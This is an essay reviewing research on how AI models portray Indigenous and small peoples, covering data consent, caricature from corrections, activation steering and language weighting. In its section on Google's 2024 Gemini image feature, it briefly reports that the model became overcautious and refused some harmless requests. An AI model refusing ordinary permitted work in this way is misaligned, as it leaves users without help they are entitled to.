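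If a people withhold their archive, an assistant will still describe them from outsiders' accounts. They may find this drawback acceptable. But a developer can't blame a bad portrayal on their refusal when the developer could have used accurate published histories.

The people entitled to a say won't all agree, either. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, told Context that peoples without sovereignty over their data will be "re-colonised". But he has also written that Māori are perhaps the biggest culprits in commercialising their own language, for example by charging for an online dictionary. He added that people only object when someone threatens a Māori-owned business. CARE gives authority to peoples and their governing bodies, but it includes no guidance on how they should settle such disputes.

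If nobody settles who can give permission, a company can pick whichever speaker says yes. Leaving the decision to a people's own institutions avoids that, but leaders may ignore members who want the tool, such as a blind speaker who would like a phone to read messages aloud. A governing body has a strong claim to control a collective archive, but a much weaker claim to control what members write and say themselves, including what they say to an assistant in their own language. A people can reverse a refusal later, but nobody can recall an openly published model, so there is more reason to wait for agreement before open release than before a small trial that the community can end.

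Diaspora members who grew up far from fluent relatives may gain the most from an assistant that can teach the language, yet have no vote in the body that governs its data. Smart and colleagues note that people can have strong ties to a language that nobody speaks fluently any more, so fluency is a poor test of who belongs. Diaspora communities can also organise themselves, as Pacific peoples in New Zealand have done with their own data sovereignty principles.

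Many peoples have no single body that could consent to the use of their language and cultural data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance suggests that communities without their own data rules use the CARE principles, which cover how outsiders should behave but not whose consent they should seek. The Alliance lists Sámi principles on data ownership and access under Finland, Sweden and Norway, but not under Russia, where Sámi also live. Relying on governments to identify the right authority would also leave out the peoples they refuse to recognise. A developer could still agree terms with the village or association that made a particular set of recordings, without treating that agreement as permission from the whole people.

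If developers use only data that a recognised authority has approved, peoples without one will stay poorly represented through no choice of their own. But using everything until someone objects puts the burden of objecting on communities that may never learn what a company took. Neither default works for all material, though requiring approval first makes most sense for recordings, voices and restricted knowledge, where a mistake does the most damage.

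Text that is already public needs a different rule. The Alliance says that CARE applies to data collected in the past, and people who put a story online for their grandchildren didn't offer it to AI companies. But a definition that covers all data about a people also includes newspaper reports, court judgments and critical histories. If using these required consent, a people's leaders could block accurate criticism, and an assistant might lose the published record of what a state did to that people. The case for removal is much stronger for restricted knowledge that someone leaked, no matter how many websites have copied it.

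Data is difficult to remove once a company has trained a model on it. Deleting the files doesn't change the model, and retraining a large one is expensive. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can leave the data out of the next version and retire the old one. With an open model like Whisper, it can only stop distributing the copies it controls. The June 2026 paper therefore asks for consent throughout a project, including before a company deploys or distributes anything. Consent before training matters even more, because it is a people's last chance to ensure that the model isn't trained on their data.

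## The case that correction can itself distort

A people could consent to the use of its data, supply good recordings, and still find that an assistant reduces its members to their traditional dress. The argument against corrections from outside is that they are likely to produce this result. Most corrections work by mentioning a group more often, and in current models mentioning the group triggers the caricature.

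### From outsiders' text to a typical person

People who live elsewhere can write much of the text about a place on Wikipedia. The University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is ‘shaped by Wikipedia editors’* describes an analysis of about 708,000 articles about places, in 44 languages, up to February 2013. In that analysis, North America had 100 times the editing power of sub-Saharan Africa, though these figures are old. Motherboard quotes the researchers' finding that "many articles about places are edited by non-locals". Kristiani, drawing on projects that document Indigenous knowledge in Indonesia, describes a similar imbalance on Wikipedia between Western and Indigenous knowledge.

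More writing by insiders would only partly help, because insiders rarely label themselves. A Sámi woman reviewing snow tyres has no reason to say she is Sámi, so a model can't learn from her review how Sámi people write about tyres. The word "Sámi" appears mostly in writing about being Sámi, or where an outsider thought it worth mentioning.

Training makes likely continuations even more likely. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 70 of every 100 passages describing someone as Sámi mention reindeer. A model that matched this rate would put reindeer in 70 of every 100 stories about Sámi people, which is already far too many. A model tuned to give the most likely answer would put them in nearly all.

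A developer who wants more Indigenous people in an assistant's stories will probably add an instruction that names them. The assistant then mentions Indigenous identity even when a request is about tyres or shift rotas, and adds stereotyped details such as reindeer.

### People and models answering the same questions

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested the first part of this argument. For each question, they collected 100 answers from members of a group, 100 from outsiders imitating that group, and 100 from each of four models told to speak from the group's perspective. They checked which set of human answers each model's answers resembled more on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons in all.

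When asked what it is like to be a member of a particular group in America today, the models gave answers closer to outsiders' than to members' in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people, 18 for people with impaired vision, and 23 for White people. White Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that calls someone White often comes from somebody else. The result for White people therefore fits the outsider-text explanation better than a general theory that models misportray whoever has least power. But most of the 16 identities showed no consistent pattern, and the effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

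Replacing the label with a name helped somewhat. Answers in the voice of "Darnell Pierre" were often closer to those of Black men than answers in the voice of "a Black man", presumably because names appear on things people write themselves. Using names did little for White personas, and it might also do little for a people whose members have published few texts under recognisable names.

All four models also gave a narrower range of answers than people did. GPT-4 described non-binary life as a uniform struggle over pronouns, while one non-binary participant explained that he used two sets of pronouns. Raising the randomness of GPT-4's output made it incoherent before it became as varied in meaning as the human answers. The models date from 2023, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on text that records who wrote it.

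Identity labels are often used in prompts just to get more varied answers, but they may not be needed for that. In most of the models tested, random personas, such as someone with a cat named George, produced at least as many distinct answers. When GPT-4 was told to answer as a Black woman, it opened replies with "Hey girl!", and when it was told to answer as a White man, it opened them with "Hey buddy".

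### Where the measure of caricature comes from

Cheng and colleagues based their caricature test on a 1975 account of drawn caricature. According to that account, a complete distortion is not a caricature, because nobody would recognise the subject.

To place a persona's answers on the test's scale from 0 to 1, they had GPT-4 write forum comments in three ways: by a persona on a topic, by an unmarked "person" on the same topic, and by the persona with no topic. They found the words that best separated the last two sets and used them to define a line running from topic to persona. If *s* is the average similarity of a set of comments to the persona end of that line, the score is

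(*s*(persona, topic) − *s*(topic only)) / (*s*(persona only) − *s*(topic only))

For example, similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 give a score of 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, which means the persona's comments are halfway between discussing the topic and merely performing the identity.

Of the 15 personas, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative ones had the highest caricature scores in the forum setting. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. A standing instruction to represent Indigenous people is also very broad, so a correction of this kind may itself produce caricature.

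The score can miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulation of a woman scored low, even though its response with no set topic was about how pleased she was with her new vacuum cleaner. The calculation also uses no human answers, so the score can't show what real members of a group would have written.

The evidence conflicts on whether adding detail to a persona makes it more representative. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the spread of personalities closer to human norms. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that richer descriptions made personas more alike and failed to reproduce the disagreements between human subgroups. Both could be true, since a simulated population can have the right overall spread while losing the differences between the groups within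 it. The second result is more worrying for a small people.

### The Gemini images of 2024

In February 2024, Google gave its Gemini assistant the ability to generate images of people, then switched the feature off within three weeks. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes one set of screenshots in which a request for a German soldier from 1943 appeared to produce images of Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniform.

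Google explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may want to see that range. The tuning failed to allow for requests that clearly should not get a range. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

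This was closer to tokenism than to caricature, because the correction added faces without regard to who had been there. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the same problem in DALL-E 3, using groups of people from real historical events. Asking for "diverse racial groups" cut its accuracy about which races took part from 64.9 to 56.6 per cent. When a language model first looked up the event on Wikipedia, accuracy rose to 68.6 per cent, higher than with no correction. The program that classified the faces had seven racial categories and none for Indigenous people, so the study can't show how either method affected their depiction.

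### Rewriting the request before the model sees it

Many image tools pass a user's request through a language model that rewrites it, usually adding detail. Users typically can't turn this step off, and on the web they can't see the rewritten request. The rewriting isn't always meant as a correction, but it lets a company add cultural content to a request. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines what three systems added.

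The researchers wrote 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", and submitted each in English without naming a place. They then submitted each request again for 31 combinations of place and language. For example, they submitted "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, and collected the images from the last two in March and April 2026.

The first score measures how much a rewritten request differs from the rewrite of the same request with no place named. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts. Requests about the United States differed least in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by those about the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35), while requests in Finnish about Finland reached 0.47. Language may explain some of this gap, since the American and British requests were in English, like the baseline.

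The second score measures flattening and is the average of two shares. *Prevalence* is the share of a place's added vocabulary that is highly distinctive of it (in the top quarter for that system). *Spread* is the share of the 280 requests that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

A place with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 would score 0.55, the same as GPT-Image's score for requests in Swedish about Finland. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. In these Swiss and Nordic cases, the ten words appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of requests, whatever the subject. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

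Urman and colleagues hold that prevalence and spread indicate flattening only when both are high, but an average of the two can be high when only one is. Switzerland, for example, ranks first despite low prevalence. The words are better evidence than the average. Below are four of the ten most distinctive words for each of five countries.

| Country | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
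| Finland | winter, snow, lake, pine | snowy, winter, pine, birch | pine, snow, birch, lake |
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, desert, papyrus | pyramid, desert, mosque, pharaonic | pyramid, palm, sand, desert |
| Australia | kangaroo, outback, aboriginal, boomerang | eucalyptus, outback, kangaroo, beach | harbour, kangaroo, outback, kookaburra |
| China | Uighur, Zhuang, Tibetan, dragon | neon, lion, skyscraper, cheongsam | dragon, skyscraper, noodle, pagoda |
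| Morocco | djellaba, Berber, tagine, desert | djellaba, mosaic, minaret, caftan | djellaba, tilework, tagine, mint |

When prompted for "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3 drew a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground. GPT-Image drew a Finnish lawyer with snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag.

The study does not include any Indigenous people as a separate category, but there are hints in its table of how these systems treat them. DALL-E 3 seems to have been instructed to vary ethnicity. It turned a plain "family" into an East Asian mother, a White father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. For Australia, China and Morocco, it added the names of Indigenous and minority peoples as well as national clichés such as boomerangs and dragons. In the two newer systems, the national clichés are still in the top ten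 but those names are not.

To test whether the rewriting changed the pictures, the researchers gave two image models with no rewriting step the original and rewritten requests for four English-speaking countries. They then scored a vision model's descriptions of the pictures. With the rewritten requests, average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.85 to 0.98 in the other. Kangaroos, cobblestones and marigolds became distinctive only after rewriting. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and curry even without rewriting. A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of rewriting from that of language, and rewriting again added clichés, including fondue and lederhosen.

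This is good evidence that an added rewriting layer can make pictures more stereotyped. However, it covers only a few countries, and the scores were already high without the rewriting.

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) found a related pattern across 206 nationalities. When DALL-E 3 rewrote the requests, it added the word "traditional" for half of the pictures that showed traditional dress and a sixth of the others. Three automatic scoring programs also rated pictures in traditional dress as better matches when the request named the country. A developer who used such scores to check a correction would therefore favor pictures in traditional dress.

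Rewriting prompts can also reduce stereotypes. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, had GPT-4o rewrite requests such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person", and the average stereotype score for nationalities fell from 0.36 to 0.14. The images showed cityscapes and corporate offices instead of markets and villages. More than half of Bangladeshis live in the countryside, so the new images also gave only a partial picture. The score measures only stereotypes, so a portrait with nothing Bangladeshi in it would get a very good score.

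### Leaving the model alone

The obvious reply is that an uncorrected model is not neutral. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, given no cultural instruction, were much closer to American values than to those of the five other countries compared, though a Mistral model was not. Qadri and colleagues found cities missing from travel advice even without correction. The first score in the rewriting study also supports this reply, since it shows America as the closest to an unmarked default.

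Users also can't always fix the default by asking. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the image model Qwen-Image requests that left out a trait such as gender or race. The model drew the stereotype in 52 per cent of pictures and the opposite in 5 per cent. The researchers had chosen scenes where the model leaned that way, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But where the default was strongest, the model followed 97 per cent of requests for the stereotype and only 54 per cent of requests against it. It drew a man every time it was asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

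Dai and colleagues also tried rewriting the requests and steering the model. A combined score for bias and accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points when they supplied the stereotype that a request evoked, but by at most 2.9 when the system had to look it up. *CulturalFrames* (2025) reports a similar success. Its researchers asked annotators what was missing from pictures, such as family members or ritual objects, and added those details to 200 requests. An automatic score rose from 7.3 to 8.4, but these were the lowest-scoring requests, which would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

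The case against correction is strong when it is a blanket instruction, and much weaker when it adds knowledge about the particular request. In principle an outsider can supply that knowledge, as Wikipedia did for the historical events, but for a small people, much of it isn't written down anywhere an outsider would look. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes work with educators in Hawaiʻi, points out that auditors without the relevant cultural knowledge often miss harms altogether.

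### What would decide it

A fair test would give one model the same requests under three conditions: with no correction, with a correction written by the developer, and with one written by members of the community concerned. Half the requests should have nothing to do with culture, because caricature is easiest to spot there. Community members would then rate each answer for accuracy and each batch of answers for variety, without knowing which condition produced them.

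If the critics are right, the developer's version will add more cultural markers to answers about things unrelated to the culture, and members will prefer the uncorrected answers. If members prefer the developer's version and its tyre reviews don't mention reindeer, the critics are wrong about that kind of correction. The community's version would show whether the problem is correction itself or who does it.

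The judges would have to come from the particular community, and in good number. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), French-speaking Swiss participants didn't notice that central Swiss culture had been confused with German culture. Swiss participants also didn't mind stereotyped pictures of Switzerland, which matched the image the country promotes to tourists, while Ugandan participants thought stereotypes of Uganda could damage tourism. A community may want to keep some of the clichés about itself, and its members may disagree about which ones.

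## Is cultural knowledge missing from models or left unused?

An assistant that leaves Norway's school policy out of an answer about the loss of Sámi languages may never have learned about the policy, or may have learned about it and failed to mention it. The answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. If the knowledge is in the model, a better prompt might bring it out without any new data collection. If it is absent, only new data will help. For a small people, that often means asking them for knowledge nobody has written down, which they can refuse to share.

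### Naming the culture

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange". When the question adds "in Japan", it answers "green", which is correct. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured how common this pattern is, using nearly 12,000 questions with two options, such as which of two names is more likely to be the user's. Each question paired an American option with one from Turkey, Russia, France or Bangladesh.

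Seven models answered in the local language with no country named, and again in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Naming the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The gain was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version, so the hint may help larger models less. For Bengali, the gain reached 68 points in Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. Including a single local word, such as "baklava", closed most of the gap.

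Some of the gap reflects reasonable behaviour. A person writing in French may live in Senegal, and GPT-4o declined to guess the user's city 64 per cent of the time when it had no context. The questions were also easy, since it takes very little knowledge of Turkey to work out that someone living there is more likely to be in Istanbul than in Chicago.

Naming the country in the prompt made the models' answers more alike and, as rated by GPT-4o, more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 open-ended requests, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 answers to each. On a scale where 1 means identical, naming the country raised the answers' average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o.

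### Steering without naming it

Steering is meant to draw out a model's cultural knowledge without naming the culture in the prompt. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the activations for prompts that included "I live in Turkey" and for the same prompts without it, then averaged each set. The difference between the two averages, called a steering vector, roughly captures what mentioning Turkey changed. They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer while the model wrote its answer.

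The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B. The accuracy figures come from a harder version of the test with five options from five countries, because with two options a vector could succeed just by steering the model away from the American option. The last two columns show how often GPT-4o picked each kind of answer in paired comparisons.

| Country | Correct: language alone / steered / country named | More stereotyped: steered / named | More faithful to the culture: steered / named |
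|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% / 72% / 86% | 11% / 13% | 46% / 18% |
| France | 23% / 31% / 86% | 27% / 19% | 31% / 17% |
| Russia | 29% / 54% / 91% | 9% / 16% | 25% / 21% |
| Turkey | 29% / 53% / 84% | 10% / 22% | 20% / 27% |

Steered answers were almost as varied as those with no country named. In most languages, though not in French, they were also less stereotyped than answers with the country named. In Turkish, they were less faithful. The margins of error are as large as 10 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Steering also gave fewer correct answers than naming the country did.

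Steering sometimes made the model describe a neighbouring country's culture. When steered towards Bangladesh and asked for a traditional dance, it described Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. When steered towards Turkey, it described the dabke of Lebanon and Syria, and gave a Syrian dip as a local recipe. A steering vector for the Sámi could similarly produce answers about Norwegian or Finnish culture.

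Other research on steering is less encouraging. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a contest on cultural questions, reports average gains of less than half a percentage point. Steering most layers made no difference, steering some made the answers worse, and the best layer changed with the language and the wording of the prompt. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found that steering one often changed others. A developer who steers a model towards a culture would therefore need to check what else has changed.

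### Building a vector from parts people can read

A vector made by subtraction is hard to inspect. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built theirs from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to. One responded to olives and olive oil and was strong for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

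The researchers ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through the model and recorded how strongly each feature responded. They kept the features that best indicated which country a statement described. A feature for breakfast would drop out, because people everywhere eat breakfast. They averaged the remaining features over each country's statements to get its profile, then subtracted the average profile of all the other countries to get a steering direction. They converted this direction back into activations, multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while the model wrote.

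They explain the method with invented figures for three countries. The last two columns apply their formula to Japan.

| Feature | Japan | United States | United Kingdom | Average of the other two | Change when steering towards Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4.67 |
| Baseball | 0 | 4.33 | 0 | 2.17 | −2.17 |
| Tea | 1.67 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 | −0.83 |

Steering towards Japan makes rice more prominent. It makes tea less prominent because the British statements mentioned tea more, even though one of the three Japanese statements mentioned green tea. Baseball also becomes less prominent; it is very popular in Japan but did not appear in the Japanese statements. The formula exaggerates what sets a country apart and suppresses what it shares with others, which is close to the definition of caricature. A profile of the Sámi made this way would probably make reindeer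 more prominent and hospitals less so. Khanuja and colleagues themselves warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures.

They also used the profiles to see which country's profile Gemma 2 9B's answers are closest to when a prompt names no country. The closest was the US profile for 33.1 per cent of answers and the UK profile for 26.9 per cent, about 60 per cent in all. The prompts were in English, and the method assigns every answer to one of the 22 countries, even if nothing in the answer is specific to any country. The result therefore suggests that the model leans towards the US and UK, but some of those answers may not have been noticeably American or British.

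Steering did better than naming the country in the prompt. Two language models compared the answers, and in the best configuration they judged the steered answer more faithful to the culture in 48 per cent of cases and less faithful in 24 per cent, with the rest tied. They judged its cultural details rarer in 53 per cent of cases and more common in 17 per cent. Combining steering with naming the country did even better, beating naming alone on faithfulness in 55 per cent of comparisons. Steering won 19 comparisons and lost 3 for Thailand, but won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt unless the prompt also named the country. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models don't necessarily lack rare cultural knowledge and that better methods can bring it out, though less well for some cultures.

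The way they tested steering probably favours it. For each country, they chose the lowest steering strength that got a higher cultural score from the judges than naming the country did. They also used the same 24 requests as Veselovsky and colleagues, which include explaining photosynthesis to a five-year-old and describing a day on Mars. The judges rated how faithful each answer was to a particular culture, such as Thai culture, so a good explanation of photosynthesis with nothing Thai in it would presumably score badly. A high score on such a request could be a sign of exoticism. The rarity score has a different weakness, since a model can invent obscure customs as well as recall them.

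### Knowing a fact and applying it

A model may link a practice to a culture when asked directly but ignore that link when making a decision. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) uses questions such as whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or an equally experienced white American to speak about feng shui. Models usually answer that either would do, which the benchmark counts as wrong because feng shui belongs to Chinese culture.

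Gemma 2 9B chose the correct identity 89 per cent of the time when asked which one is most associated with an item, but only 26 per cent of the time when it had to use that association in a decision. Mistral's Nemo had the smallest gap, at 93 and 71 per cent.

Floro and Benedetto traced part of the connection between an item and its associated identity to two or three attention heads in each model. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier words while it processes a later one. Cutting the connection in these heads weakened the effect by 9 to 23 per cent. Doing the same to 400 random selections of heads from the same layers never weakened it as much. The same heads carried the connection before instruction training, so the models seem to form it during pretraining.

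Making the link two or three times stronger raised scores on the cultural questions by only one to three points. At five times the original strength, the models also began choosing speakers by ethnicity for neutral topics such as cryptocurrency trading.

This is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than the gap suggests. Fairness training may be why a model doesn't choose a speaker by ethnicity, and Floro and Benedetto leave open whether it should choose differently. Some of the 89 per cent may also be guesswork. When the correct answer was that neither identity had any connection to the item, Gemma gave it only 68 per cent of the time and Nemo only 38 per cent. The benchmark includes Indigenous and tribal groups, but it has just 66 items, chosen mainly from an American point of view.

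Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations better in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study of 2,150 general facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text leading up to the fact and had it complete the passage. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it in two directions, with two wordings for each. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

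GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 per cent. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Strong models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 points lower.

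This is encouraging for what Wikipedia already covers about a small people, since an assistant that seems ignorant of a documented event may only need time to reason or a better question. But recalling more of Wikipedia also means recalling more of what outsiders wrote, and the assistant may recall only one version of events. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 obscure questions with several documented accounts each. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one account, but even the best gave all of them only 52 per cent of the time. If a people's families tell an origin story differently, an assistant could repeat only the version a missionary published.

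### Which language reaches the knowledge

A question in the local language tests both whether the model can read it and whether it knows the answer. To separate these, *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages. It compared English with the local language first on general questions, where any difference should come from language skill, and then on questions about local culture. Subtracting the first difference from the second leaves the local language's advantage in reaching cultural knowledge.

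Telugu and Nepali had the least data of the 13 languages. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly in English, the study's averages imply that its chance in Telugu or Nepali is about 23 per cent for a general question and 43 per cent for a cultural one. Using these languages still lowers accuracy, but much less when the topic is local. After the researchers adjusted for language skill, the local language had an advantage in 98 per cent of model-language pairs. They conclude that a poor score in a local language does not necessarily mean that cultural knowledge is missing.

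Translation could explain part of this result. The general questions came from an English test and were translated into the local languages, while the cultural questions started in the local languages and were translated into English. If translation makes questions less clear, models would score higher on each set in its original language, which would look like better access to knowledge. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem. The researchers also excluded any model that scored 35 per cent or less on any set of questions, so the result doesn't apply where a model can barely read the language, as with many Indigenous languages.

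*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Models wrote out chains of cultural knowledge about five countries, and the chains were better in English, even for cultures such as China's and Indonesia's. The two findings could both be true, since writing a chain of customs takes more skill in a language than choosing an answer. In the Igbo study, only one model did better on culture when asked in Igbo.

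### How culture thins out in the training data

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most work on culture for assuming that models already have the knowledge and only need help using it. Researchers at the AI company Cohere's research lab used a language model to label 5.6 million items from datasets that developers use at different stages of training. An item counted as cultural if it involved things like customs, values, stereotypes or local food.

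| Dataset | Stage | Cultural items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction fine-tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training to reason | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction fine-tuning, written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |

Much of the drop comes from subject matter, as mathematics alone makes up about 42 per cent of the labelled Dolci items. But culture also becomes rarer within the same subject. In the humanities and arts, its share falls from 88 per cent in pretraining to 49 per cent in Dolci. The Aya Dataset shows that instruction data can contain more cultural content than this.

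The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The researchers labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the users' requests for later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. Their pretraining sample also included as many documents for languages the size of Icelandic as for German, which no ordinary training run does. Both choices would exaggerate the fall. The labelling model would understate it, because it counted nearly all translation requests as cultural, including one for a fight between a knight and a king in Brazilian Portuguese. Human reviewers often disagreed with the model and each other about what was cultural. None of this seems enough to explain a fall from 65 per cent to under 1.

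The cultural material also covers places unevenly. Of the 50 places that appear most often in the pretraining sample's cultural items, only one is in Africa and one in South America. Places with little coverage tend to have languages with little text, which Sahu and colleagues say makes their cultures "doubly-hard to learn".

They then tried two remedies on a small model with 3.35 billion parameters. First, they trained the finished assistant further on only the cultural 15 per cent of an instruction dataset. Second, they trained the underlying pretrained model on the whole dataset, with each item tagged by type of culture, place, subject and task, and compared the result with a version trained on the same data without tags. The table shows the change in percentage points.

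| What the test measures | Further training on cultural items | Adding tags |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what is acceptable in a country (NormAd) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Everyday cultural facts (BLEnD) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | −5.0 | 0.0 |

Selecting cultural items from general data barely helped and made the model worse at mathematics, though Sahu and colleagues note that others have had more success with data people had gathered for its cultural content. The tags added no new text but helped a good deal with norms and stereotypes. So although the study blames the data, its best result supports the view that models make poor use of what they have. The tags didn't help with cultural facts, as one would expect if those facts were missing.

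The results by region are consistent with this. Before either remedy, the finished assistant correctly answered 63 per cent of everyday questions about the United States in English, compared with 33 per cent for Assam in India and 23 per cent for northern Nigeria. It scored only 8 per cent on the Assam questions in the local language. Neither remedy raised the score for northern Nigeria above 23 per cent.

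### A people with almost no text

Most of the evidence for unused knowledge comes from cultures for which models have plenty of data. Khanuja and colleagues drew on a collection covering more than 240 countries and regions, but kept only the 22 with at least 500 statements. The smallest of these, Ireland and Scotland, each have around five million people and centuries of writing in English. The researchers point out that the method could work for any group, but someone would first have to supply the statements. If outsiders wrote them, the vector would push the model towards the outsiders' idea of the group.

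Steering can't amplify knowledge that a model never learned. If a model gives an Indian dance when asked about Bangladesh, a country of over 170 million people, it is likely to do worse for a people with a few thousand members. It might substitute details from a larger neighbouring culture or invent something, and a reader from elsewhere couldn't tell.

For most small peoples, models probably have some cultural knowledge they don't use and lack other knowledge entirely. Norway's school policy is well documented, so a large model has probably learned about it. The study of peoples on China's border similarly found that models left out ties to relatives abroad but could confirm those ties when asked. But the rules about who may perform a particular joik may exist only in people's memories, in which case no prompt can make a model provide them.

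Some cultural knowledge has been written down but may be missing from models. Developers can supply it by searching a collection of texts for passages relevant to a user's question and adding them to the prompt. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) did this with facts from 151 Indonesian journals and reports strong gains on a test of Indonesian culture. With Indonesian Wikipedia added, accuracy reached 81.4 per cent. Some of the gain, especially from Wikipedia, may come from prompting the model to use what it had already learned. Indonesia has more than 700 languages, but the journals were all in Indonesian or English, so this method leaves out anything recorded only in the other languages.

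A developer could find out whether its model lacks cultural knowledge or fails to use it by adapting Calderon and colleagues' test. Sámi reviewers would choose passages from published Sámi writing, and the developer would check whether the model can fill in facts from those passages. If it can, prompting or steering is worth trying; otherwise, the developer needs the text and the agreement of whoever has authority over it. The test doesn't suit unpublished knowledge, because the reviewers would have to give that knowledge to the company to test for it.

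Developers still need consent to draw out cultural knowledge that a model already has. Some of that knowledge is there because an ethnographer published a story that its owners restrict to certain people. Better recall would make an assistant more likely to tell that story to anyone who asks.

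## Does giving small languages more weight in pretraining help?

When a model lacks knowledge of a culture or can barely write its language, a developer may still have some text to train it on and must decide how often the model should see that text. Upweighting means showing the model some data more often than its natural share of the training data would give. It requires no new text, and it avoids instructions that name a people, which invite caricature.

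Pretraining on languages in proportion to the available text serves small languages badly. Chang, Arnett and colleagues point out in *Goldfish* (2024) that the multilingual model XGLM was trained on over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, although Quechua has more speakers. In 24 per cent of the languages they compared, the 4.5-billion-parameter version of XGLM predicted text worse than a simple table of which token tends to follow which.

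### How upweighting works

Developers usually set the shares of all languages with one rule. They count the tokens *n* in each language, raise each count to a power α between 0 and 1, and divide by the sum over all languages:

share of language *i* = nᵢ^α / Σⱼ nⱼ^α

The training program then draws text from each language with that probability. At α = 1, every language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Many papers instead give a "temperature" τ, which equals 1/α. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of tokenizers for languages used in Southeast Asia, set τ to 1.21 (α of about 0.83), which lowered English's share of the training text from 94.3 to 89.7 per cent.

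Suppose a developer has one trillion tokens in one language, one billion in another and one million in a third. Raising each count to the power α = 0.3 gives about 3,981, 501 and 63, so the smallest language gets 63 / 4,545, or 1.4 per cent, of the training tokens. In a training run of one trillion tokens, that is 13.9 billion tokens, which repeats the same million tokens about 13,900 times.

| α | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language | Passes over the smallest corpus |
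|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0016% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 96.8% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 970 |
| 0.3 | 87.6% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 13,900 |

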